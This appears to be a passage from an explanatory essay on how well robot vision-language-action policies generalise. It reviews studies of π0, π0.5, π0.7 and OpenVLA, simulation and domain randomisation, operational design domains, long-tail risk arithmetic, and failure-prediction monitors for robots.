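*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. The researchers recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object and whether the robot completed the task. They call the first measure "intention", although it records only movement. The table gives the results (%) for a version of π0 they had trained further on household demonstrations.

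| Type of task | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Unfamiliar object to put it on | 100.0 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Object described by a commonsense clue | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Commonsense clue and distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

When the destination was unfamiliar, the arm always came close to the right object but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Failures like these occur after the robot has found the object, so choosing the wrong one can't explain them.

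A new scene is only one cause of failure. Even on the original tasks, the gap between coming close and finishing was more than 50 points. The policies also tended to grasp a Coke can, which was absent from the household data, more reliably than a carrot, which was common in it. An object's shape can evidently matter more than whether the robot has seen it before.

Fang and colleagues also found that changing only the destination could alter the grasping success rate by up to 40%. Picking up a carrot should require the same grasp whether it is going onto a plate or a keyboard. The policy's grasp seems to depend on parts of the scene that shouldn't matter, which suggests that some apparent execution failures also involve shortcuts.

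Coming close to an object is fairly weak evidence that the policy understood the instruction. The original scenes contained only the object to move and its destination, so the robot had few chances to choose wrongly. When researchers added an orange to a scene where the instruction called for orange juice, all the models often moved the wrong object. Adding a toy rabbit caused a similar problem when the instruction described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, although neither the toy nor the description had done so alone.

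### What robot training does to earlier knowledge

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, an image-and-text model that can answer questions about pictures. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that knowledge still influences a robot's choices. The robot had to answer each question by placing a cube on one of two pictures. The researchers asked each of 1,720 questions twice, swapping the pictures the second time, so a robot that always chose the left would score 50%.

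The movement was kept simple so that most errors would come from choosing the wrong picture. The table compares two VLAs with Prismatic, the vision-language model that OpenVLA was built from. Prismatic answered in text.

| Topic | Prismatic (%) | OpenVLA (%) | Magma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Time | 96 | 49 | 77 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 94 |
| Living world | 82 | 52 | 77 |
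| Counting | 52 | 48 | 51 |

OpenVLA's score on colour shows that it could put the cube in the right place. Its scores on time and celebrities were no better than guessing, although Prismatic answered almost all of those questions correctly. Most of the other VLAs showed a similar pattern. Magma did much better, probably because its developers had combined robot training with further training on images and text, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

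A model can score low for reasons other than losing knowledge in robot training. Prismatic scored close to chance on counting before any robot training, so OpenVLA had little counting ability to lose. PaliGemma, the source of π0, scored about 50% in every category of the text test, even on colour, where π0 scored 86% with the cube. The text test must have missed some of what PaliGemma could do. Fang and colleagues questioned PaliGemma in a different way and found that it understood their robot instructions reasonably well.

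Kachaev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct picture from the activity of each layer of the VLAs. It was most accurate in the middle layers and less accurate in those closer to the action output. For π0, its best accuracy was 65% in the vision-language part and 55% in the part that produces movements. Some of the information therefore remained after robot training but had little influence on what the robot did. The classifier can detect information whether or not the network uses it.

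Changing how a model is trained gives stronger evidence of cause. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can in simulation from 36.7% to 12.1%. The researchers then trained another version from the same starting networks. They kept an unchanged copy of one image-processing network, represented the robot's actions as strings of digits and continued training on images and text. This version succeeded in 90.3% of attempts with the original wording and 84.5% with the new wording.

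Grover and colleagues also tested a version without the unchanged copy. Both versions averaged about 78% success in familiar conditions. With reworded instructions, the version without the copy picked up the can in 62.5% of attempts, 22 percentage points below the full version, but it did about 4 points better at moving one object near another. Preserving the earlier network helps with some changes, but the benefit depends on the task and the model. With the same three changes to its training, π0 still fell from 83.4% to 55.4% when the researchers reworded the can instruction.

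## How far does more varied training help?

When a policy fails because its training covered too few situations, training it on more of them can help, and this works well for tidying up in unfamiliar homes. In one experiment, a policy trained in about a hundred other places did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. Variety has helped less when the task is new. The strongest results come from a company testing its own models.

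### From 3 homes to 104

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built to control wheeled robots with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes.

To test how much the number of homes matters, the researchers trained separate versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They set the length of training so that every version used the same number of distinct samples. A version trained on more locations therefore had fewer samples from each, and any improvement had to come from variety rather than the amount of data.

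They then tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were in none of the training sets. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations.

The researchers also trained a model whose data included recordings from the test homes. The model trained on 104 locations performed about as well. This comparison measures the generalisation gap more cleanly than comparing familiar rooms with new ones, because both models were tested in the same rooms. Being in a new home therefore hurt the robot's performance very little. The robot still made mistakes, but it would probably have made most of them in a familiar home too.

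The result depended on data from other robots and the web. Two further models were trained without it, one only on recordings from the test homes and the other only on recordings from the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse, so even training on recordings from the test homes was not enough by itself.

### What the other data added

Household recordings from the wheeled robots made up 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first phase of training. The rest included recordings of stationary robot arms in many homes and of various robots in laboratories, as well as captioned images and questions from the web.

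*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post announcing the model, gives results for versions that each lacked one of these sources. The robot had to pick a named object out of five and put it away. The researchers placed the right object further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The table shows how often (%) each version chose the right object and how often it also put that object in the right place.

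| Training data | Familiar categories: right object | Familiar categories: put away | New categories: right object | New categories: put away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory recordings | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No fixed arms in homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

The full model scored higher on new categories, but that test used different objects, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles, and the only destination was a drawer. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier.

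Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar categories but lowered success with new ones by 20 points. The web data seems to have helped the robot connect unfamiliar names to objects, a step where Wilcox and colleagues found that robot policies often failed. The web data made no significant difference to the longer household chores.

The recordings from fixed arms mattered most. These arms are light and easy to carry, so the company could record in a wider range of homes than it could with the wheeled robots. All the versions in the experiment with 3 to 104 locations had first trained on recordings from other robots, presumably including the fixed arms, so even the 3-location version had some training data from many homes. Without recordings from other robots, a robot may need to train in far more than 104 homes.

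### Trials in three real homes

Black and colleagues also tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put away dishes, laundry and other items, with ten trials of each task. Most tasks took two to five minutes. They report that π0.5 succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home and that its scores were similar to those in the mock rooms. In other demonstrations, it worked for 10 to 15 minutes, cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom.

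Some homes had drawer handles the robot had never encountered or cabinets that were physically hard for it to open. When the robot wiped up a spill, its arm could block the camera's view of the spill. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

The homes and objects were new, but all the tasks that the researchers scored were also in the training data. The researchers also gave credit for partial success. Clearing four dishes was worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink, so a robot that moved three of the four to the sink would score 75%.

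A model that performs well in new homes can still struggle with smaller changes after it has trained further on a narrow task, as π0.5 did with the moved table in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

### New tasks and an unfamiliar robot

Collecting more varied data also creates a problem, because people do the same task differently. Some fold a shirt quickly and neatly, while others take longer or use another method. A policy that copies all of them without distinguishing between them may learn a mixture that works worse than any single method.

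Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the company tried to solve this by labelling the recordings in more detail. The labels give the speed of each attempt, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes. Some training examples also include a picture of what the scene should look like at the end of the next step. When people use the robot, they can ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes, and a second AI model can generate the pictures.

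To test the labels, the researchers ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Adding weaker recordings could make the models trained without labels worse, but the models trained with labels kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell.

In another experiment, the researchers trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks that were new to it. Together with the earlier experiment on homes, this is good evidence that variety provides a benefit that more data alone does not.

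Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are large, heavy industrial machines. The company had recorded most of its folding data on small, light robots and had none from the UR5e arms. π0.7 still folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts by remote control. π0.7 also departed from the movements it had learned. People using the smaller robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

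The human operators were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because these arms are hard to steer remotely and it was their first try. They would presumably have improved with practice. But the test does show that a skill can transfer to a very different robot with no further training.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training. In the data, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled and π0.7 did much better. It could move food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of a task in the data, only with the help of the generated pictures. More varied and better-labelled training can therefore make a robot less likely to ignore an instruction and do what it usually does in a familiar scene.

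### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's post *π0.7* (2026) describes a test of the model with an air fryer, which the company's staff had never deliberately taught the robot to use. When told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

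The researchers then used several coaching sessions to train the part of the system that decides what to do next. Afterwards, the robot could do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach. Nobody had to record new arm movements, because the model could already produce them and only had to learn the right order.

It is hard to tell how new the task was. When the company's researchers searched the training data, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. They considered these quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in one DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The test task was nearly the same, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

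Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much training data, they can't be certain which tasks are new to the model. They argue that this matters little in practice, since a robot that can recombine what it knows is useful whether or not the result counts as new. That is reasonable if the aim is just to get a task done, but it matters a great deal whether the data contained a close match when predicting how the robot will do with the next appliance.

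Even by the company's own figures, π0.7 does worse on new tasks. It often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, compared with 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### Tests by other researchers

Physical Intelligence ran all of these trials itself. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large independent test of π0.5 and four other VLAs, but it does not include π0.7. In September and October 2026, operators tried the models at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, food courts, homes and factories. They made up tasks using whatever was available, then ran two systems in turn on the same task without knowing which was which.

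None of the systems had trained on the tasks they were tested on, and none completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six categories, which ranged from picking and placing to using tools. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

These scores are far below those in the company's own trials, but the two sets of results don't conflict, because the tests differed. The operators could invent any feasible task, while Black and colleagues tested tasks from the training data. The VLAs also ran on different robots, using versions trained on a standard set of recordings for each. And Nguyen and colleagues counted only complete successes in these figures, so the robot that moved three dishes out of four would score 0 instead of 75%. The low scores are a better guide to how well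 current robots do arbitrary jobs in arbitrary places.

The tests also included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which are general-purpose AI models rather than specialised robot policies. They made more progress than the VLAs in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265, and the rest were ties, but neither approach made the robots reliable. Much of the variety that helps a robot in a new place may therefore come from text and images instead of robot recordings.

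In a second set of tests, the researchers gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. π0.5 then succeeded in 84.0% of attempts with a Franka research arm, 93.6% with a pair of YAM arms and 77.6% with a cheap SO-101 arm. The tasks differed from those in the first set, so the success rates are not directly comparable, but the improvement suggests that a modest amount of local training data can make a large difference.

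The effect of local practice varied by model. After training on the same demonstrations, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 88% of attempts. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks.

### Variety from simulation

Simulation can supply variety more easily, because a computer can generate thousands of different kitchens. But policies trained in simulation lose performance when they run on physical robots, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond with a slight delay, real cameras produce noisier images, and real objects slide and bend in ways that simulators only approximate. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* notes that even high-fidelity simulators differ from reality in appearance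 and physics.

One way to reduce the gap is to measure the robot carefully and make the simulator more accurate. Domain randomisation takes a different approach and varies the simulator, so that reality falls somewhere within the range covered. At the start of each attempt, the program picks new values for visual properties, such as lighting, textures and camera position, and for physical ones, such as weight, friction and the delay before a motor responds. If ξ stands for one set of these values, training looks for the policy π that maximises

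E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)}[R(π, ξ)]

R(π, ξ) is the expected reward of policy π in a simulator with values ξ, and p(ξ) describes how often each set of values comes up.

Suppose an engineer thinks a floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the true value is 0.6. A policy trained only at 0.8 may push off too hard and slip. If training covers values from 0.4 to 1.0, the policy has to learn to walk in a way that works across the whole range, or to detect a slippery floor from how the robot's feet move. The engineer then only needs to know a range that contains the true value.

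Engineers usually choose the ranges from measurements and judgement. If a range is too narrow, real conditions may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the policy may fail to learn, or may become overcautious because the same behaviour has to work on both ice and rubber. Some methods start with narrow ranges and widen them automatically as the policy improves.

Someone still has to choose which properties to vary, and the simulator has to be able to represent them. A simulator that treats every object as rigid can't simulate a towel, however much it varies weight and friction. The variation also has to be independent of the task, or it can strengthen a shortcut, as the extra camera positions did in the simulations by Xing and colleagues.

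Walking has transferred from simulation to physical robots better than handling objects has, partly because engineers have less to model. To simulate walking, they mainly need to model the robot's body and the ground. They know the weight of each leg and the strength of each motor, and these stay much the same from one building to the next. To simulate housework, they also need to model every object the robot might pick up, including soft or slippery items and half-full containers.

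Walking also tolerates larger errors than grasping. A foot that lands 2 cm from its intended spot can usually still support the robot, which can correct its balance on the next step. A gripper that is 2 cm off may miss the handle of a mug or knock it over. Finally, a robot can keep its balance largely with sensors that measure its joint angles and tilt, and these are fairly easy to simulate. To find a mug on a crowded counter, it needs cameras, and realistic camera images are harder to simulate.

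How well training in simulation transfers to a physical robot is a matter of degree. Walking on ice or deep mud involves contact forces that are hard to model, while training to pick up identical rigid boxes may transfer well. But for the messy objects in a home, developers such as Physical Intelligence have relied heavily on recordings from physical robots.

### One demonstration and a few hours of practice

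A robot might not need training data for every situation if it could learn quickly after it arrived. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, the August 2026 study that compared 50 demonstrations with one demonstration plus trial and error, tested how much π0.5 can learn this way.

On ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, the pretrained π0.5 model never succeeded. After training on a single demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 33.5% of attempts. It usually approached the right objects in the right order but often failed to grasp or align them. The researchers then added a small network that learned by reinforcement to correct the model's movements, with task success as its only goal. This raised the average success rate to 91.2%.

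Without the single demonstration, the robot never succeeded by chance, so it had nothing to learn from and its score stayed at 0%.

The method also worked on a physical pair of arms. On a task that involved putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate, success rose from 4 of 15 attempts (27%) to 12 of 15 (80%) after five to six hours of practice. On an easier task with coloured blocks, it rose from 40% to 67%.

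The researchers then changed the simulated tasks to see how far the new skills extended. New colours, new textures and reworded instructions did little damage, which they attribute to the broad training that π0.5 already had. Changes that required different movements were much harder:

- When they replaced an object with one of the same type but a different shape, average success over four tasks fell from 92.5% to 29.0%. The result depended on the grip. A task with a black bowl fell only from 98.7% to 90.7%, while one with a mug fell from 89.3% to 20.7%.
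- When they swapped the starting positions of two objects, average success over five tasks fell from 88.7% to 0%.
- When they replaced the target with an entirely different kind of object, in the one task for which they report this test, the policy failed both before and after reinforcement learning.

Swapping the objects' positions gave the most revealing result, because both objects were familiar and still on the table. The robot had apparently learned where to reach instead of which object to reach for, much like the policies that Emukpere and colleagues tested.

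The failure with a different object is compatible with the 94% that Physical Intelligence reported for new categories, because the robots had practised differently. Physical Intelligence's test involved picking things up and putting them in a drawer, which π0.5 had practised with many objects in many homes. In the adaptation study, the robot learned the task only from one demonstration and from practice with the same objects. Its failure shows how narrow a newly learned skill can be, but not whether practice with a wider range of objects would have enabled it to handle the different one.

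Some of that range doesn't require more human work. The curriculum that closed much of the gap with the 50-demonstration policy gradually widened the area in which the objects started. It did not teach the robot new ways of gripping, and the researchers think the method still can't handle tasks that need them.

### The cost of another home and another task

Physical Intelligence's 400 hours of household recordings came from about 100 homes, or roughly 4 hours per home. This figure excludes time spent on travel and labelling, as well as the much larger amount of other data that the result depended on.

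Teaching a robot a new task can take about as much effort. Nguyen and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task, which would take under two hours to record if each lasted a minute. The adaptation study needed one demonstration and five to six hours of practice on the physical robot. Coaching π0.7 to use the air fryer took several sessions of spoken instructions, but coaching works only if the model can already make the necessary movements.

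Recordings from one home can help a robot with many tasks and in other homes, whereas recordings of one task help mainly with similar tasks. Recordings of pouring, for example, may help a robot water a plant but will do little to help it thread a needle. For the four chores that Black and colleagues tested, a robot that had trained in about 100 homes gained little from recordings of the test homes. There is no comparable sign that robots are running out of new tasks to learn.

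Suppose a company wants three types of robot to do 50 tasks in 100 homes. If every combination needed its own recordings, the company would have to collect 15,000 sets (3 × 50 × 100). If a model could learn about homes, tasks and robot bodies separately and then combine them, the company might need only 153 (3 + 50 + 100). The experiment with 104 locations suggests that homes can largely be learned separately, and the shirt-folding result suggests that some skills can move between robots. Tasks are harder to learn separately and combine. π0.7's success rate on new tasks is 60% to 80%, and the policy in the adaptation study failed when two familiar objects changed places.

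## What can designers anticipate, and what do they miss?

More varied training widens the range of situations a robot can handle, but its designers still have to decide where it may work and what it should do when something unexpected happens. They can write down the conditions they built it for, test it against known dangers and estimate how often new ones will turn up. They can't foresee every danger, so the robot also has to detect when something is going wrong. Current robots do that unreliably, and stopping when they detect a problem isn't always safe.

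### Writing down where a robot may work

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, road types) in which a system's makers designed it to work. A short one for a delivery robot might read:

> The robot carries parcels of up to 10 kg on pavements and marked crossings in the town centre, between 7 am and 10 pm, at no more than 6 km/h. It operates in dry weather or light rain, at air temperatures above 0 °C. It does not operate on ice or snow, or where roadworks have closed the pavement.

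Most of a delivery robot's operating rules are easy to apply. Staff can check the time, the forecast and the parcel's weight before the robot leaves. But suppose a crew digs up half the pavement and lays a plywood ramp down to a fenced strip of road for pedestrians. It isn't clear whether the pavement is now closed or whether the strip counts as pavement. Engineers could reasonably disagree, but the robot still has to do something. The company could add a rule allowing temporary walkways with a fence on the traffic side, but the next crew might use plastic tape instead.

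The condition about ice is clearly worded but hard to check. A shaded patch of pavement can freeze while the air is at 2 °C, so a robot that relies on a thermometer may drive onto ice without detecting that it has left its ODD. The limits protect people only if the robot or its supervisor can tell when it has crossed them.

### Known and unknown dangers

A car can cause a crash even when none of its parts has broken, for example because its software misreads a sign. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise when the specification leaves something out or the system doesn't perform well enough. A 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a car that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. The standard applies only to series-production road vehicles, which excludes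 most pavement robots, but their designers can borrow its method.

The method sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. For the delivery robot, the four groups might include these situations:

| | Developers know about it | Developers don't know about it yet |
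|---|---|---|
| Robot behaves safely | A pram coming the other way on a wide pavement | A marching band, for which the robot happens to stop |
| Robot behaves hazardously | Low sun that hides the kerb from its camera | A thin dog lead stretched across its path |

Developers can deal with a known hazard by changing the system, restricting where it runs or handing control to a person. For the low sun, they might add a second sensor or keep the robot off certain streets in the evening. They have to search for unknown hazards, for instance by randomly varying the details of test scenarios. Once a test reveals the problem with the dog lead, it becomes a known hazard they can work on. They also need statistical evidence that the remaining risk is small enough.

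The number of situations in each group is a poor guide to the danger. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that risk also depends on how often a situation occurs and how badly it can end, so one unknown hazard that comes up daily may matter more than a hundred that come up once a decade. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, reports that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios are tolerable or how probable they may be. Each company therefore has to set and justify its own limit on acceptable risk.

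### Why the list is never complete

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the example of a rowing boat to show why it is hard to list every condition a rule depends on. The rule that people can cross a river by boat holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, the boat doesn't leak, and so on. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The rule "cross when the signal is green" has the same problem, because a delivery robot shouldn't cross in front of an ambulance, into floodwater, or when a police officer is holding up a hand.

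McCarthy's remedy was to have a program assume that nothing is wrong unless the facts it has imply otherwise, so that it can reach a decision without checking an endless list of possible problems. But if a boat has a leak and the program has no information about it, the program will still conclude that the boat is safe. With learned policies, engineers don't have to write such rules, but demonstrations and the ranges engineers choose for a simulator also leave cases out.

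In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource and work out the details as they act. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids but can't plan each stroke, because the right stroke depends on what the water is doing at that moment. Suchman had watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help system, which interpreted whatever they did as a step in a plan its designers had written. When people were doing something else, the instructions could be useless or misleading.

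If Suchman is right, a longer ODD can't close the gap between plans and situations, and the robot would need some ability to work out what a situation calls for. Plans would still be useful, since the canoeist is better off with one. Her argument also doesn't show how often the gap matters, which depends on the robot and the place.

Many of the cases designers miss are new combinations of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a driverless car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman points out that any respectable training set contains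 pedestrians, poles and stop signs.

The number of combinations grows quickly. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and gives a total of 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems could occur. That total includes the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, still far too many to test one by one.

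### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a delivery fleet faces 1,000 kinds of hazardous event, and each kind occurs independently about once per million miles. The chance that a particular kind has not occurred after *m* million miles is e^(−m). After one million miles this is 0.368, so about 368 kinds remain unseen. Together they occur about 368 times per million miles, so the fleet meets a new kind about every 2,700 miles.

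| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 miles |
| 1 million | 368 | 2,700 miles |
| 3 million | 50 | 20,000 miles |
| 5 million | 7 | 150,000 miles |

In this example, testing works well if the company can afford five million miles and every fix succeeds. It works much less well when there are more kinds of surprise and each is rarer. In a talk, Koopman (2018) compared two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles overall. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Only 1% of them appear in a billion miles of testing, and fixing that 1% increases the average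 distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail because much of the total risk comes from events that are each very rare. Koopman's figures are illustrative, and he put a question mark beside the claim that real roads follow this pattern.

A company can use its logs to roughly estimate how often its vehicles will meet new kinds of events. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. In the example with 1,000 kinds, about 368 would have occurred exactly once after a million miles, which gives the correct rate of 368 new kinds per million miles. A company whose log contains many one-off events can therefore expect many more new kinds. The estimate assumes that future miles resemble past ones, so it is least reliable just after a fleet moves to a new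 city.

Tests without any failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a robot fails at an average rate *r* per trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A delivery robot that makes 300 crossings without a mistake could still fail on one crossing in a hundred.

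Cars must be driven enormous distances to test how often they have serious accidents. According to RAND, an American research institute, the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 3.9 million miles without an injury and about 275 million without a death. According to the website Driverless Future, the distance for injuries rises to 5.4 million miles if crashes are counted instead of injured people, since one crash can injure several.

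These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update and every change in the places where the cars drive could invalidate earlier experience. If a company updates its software weekly, it may never drive 275 million miles with one version.

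### Can a robot notice trouble instead?

Designers may not need to foresee every case if the robot can detect trouble and stop. The delivery robot doesn't have to know what a plywood ramp is if it can tell that it is unsure, wait and call for help. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) makes a similar proposal for driverless cars. It argues that finding and fixing failures one at a time may never make them safe enough, so they will also need a way to detect surprises. The robot can sense the actual situation, which its designers could only imagine, but *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that by then it is too late for anyone to test the robot's decision.

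Engineers usually add a monitor, a second program that scores the risk of the robot's behaviour and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity contains signs of coming failure. They ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle lowered its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of one layer of the network to recognise the last 15 or so steps before a failure.

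The classifier scored 0.972 on a measure called AUROC, which means it would rate a random step from just before a failure as riskier than a random earlier step 97.2% of the time. A monitor that looked for unstable actions scored 0.496, no better than guessing. But the classifier was tested on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed that the researchers had used to train it. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, its score dropped to 0.689.

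The classifier also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of such attempts in the main test. Even so, a household robot that stopped three times while clearing a table would soon annoy its owner.

Frequent false alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of moments precede a failure, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those moments and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 precede a failure, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

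Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, write this calculation as a formula:

P(failure | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the failure rate, t is the share of failures the monitor detects, and f is its false-alarm rate. In the example, cutting f from 5% to 0.1% would make about 90% of alarms correct.

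They apply the formula to whole attempts instead of single moments. If 10% of attempts fail, and the monitor again catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, two-thirds of its alarms are right. But a false-alarm rate of 5% per attempt is much harder to achieve than 5% per moment, because the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during one attempt. In Mahato and Ren's test, warnings were active in only 2.63% of steps, yet there were more than three warnings per attempt.

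### Monitors in unfamiliar situations

A failure monitor is most useful in unfamiliar situations, but a learned monitor is itself trained on a limited range of situations. Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, to teach it the signs of a coming failure. They then set its alarm threshold to meet targets for both false alarms and failures detected in time. On new attempts at familiar tasks, the monitor met both targets in every run where their method had found a suitable threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of those runs.

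On physical robots, the monitor detected 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On most unseen tasks, it did better than the other monitors tested. The method sets no threshold when the data can't support the targets, so a company at least gets a warning before relying on the monitor. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs.

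A monitor may miss new kinds of failure partly because it was trained on recorded ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recordings of failures. It measures how unusual the network's internal activity is and whether successive batches of planned movements disagree. But a robot can work safely in an unusual scene and fail in a familiar-looking one. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector that looks for visible signs of failure with a predictor that also considers the robot's next actions. In one example, only the predictor raised an alarm when the gripper turned too far while grasping.

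### What happens after the alarm

An accurate alarm helps little if it comes too late or if the response does too much harm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this by saving a simulated robot's state throughout each attempt, then trying different responses from the saved states. They examined 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes. In only 14 did the robot have an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it simply carried on from any of the saved states. When the robot could also pause, release any object it was holding, back away and try again, the number rose to 34. For a version of the policy that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the same manoeuvre did more harm than carrying on.

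They also calculated when stopping the robot and resetting the task saves time overall. Stopping a doomed attempt saves only the time the robot would have wasted, while stopping a good one adds an unnecessary reset and a new attempt. They assumed that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful attempts. Even a detector that recognised every doomed attempt at the start would then waste more time than it saved if it also stopped more than about 2.0% to 3.3% of the good ones. One real monitor, which checked how long the arm had gone without moving much, would have needed a false-alarm rate below about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

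This is a useful correction to studies that report only accuracy, but it doesn't show that monitors are a waste of money. The robots in the experiment failed only by running out of time, and the calculation doesn't account for damage or injury. If a failure could spill boiling water on a child, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

### When stopping is unsafe

A delivery robot that stops on a pavement usually causes little trouble, but on a tram line it could cause a crash. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors will fall over. In the draft standard, ISO therefore defines a fallback as either continuing to drive or reaching a "minimal risk condition". For a car, that might mean driving slowly to the hard shoulder, so the system must still work well enough after a fault to get there.

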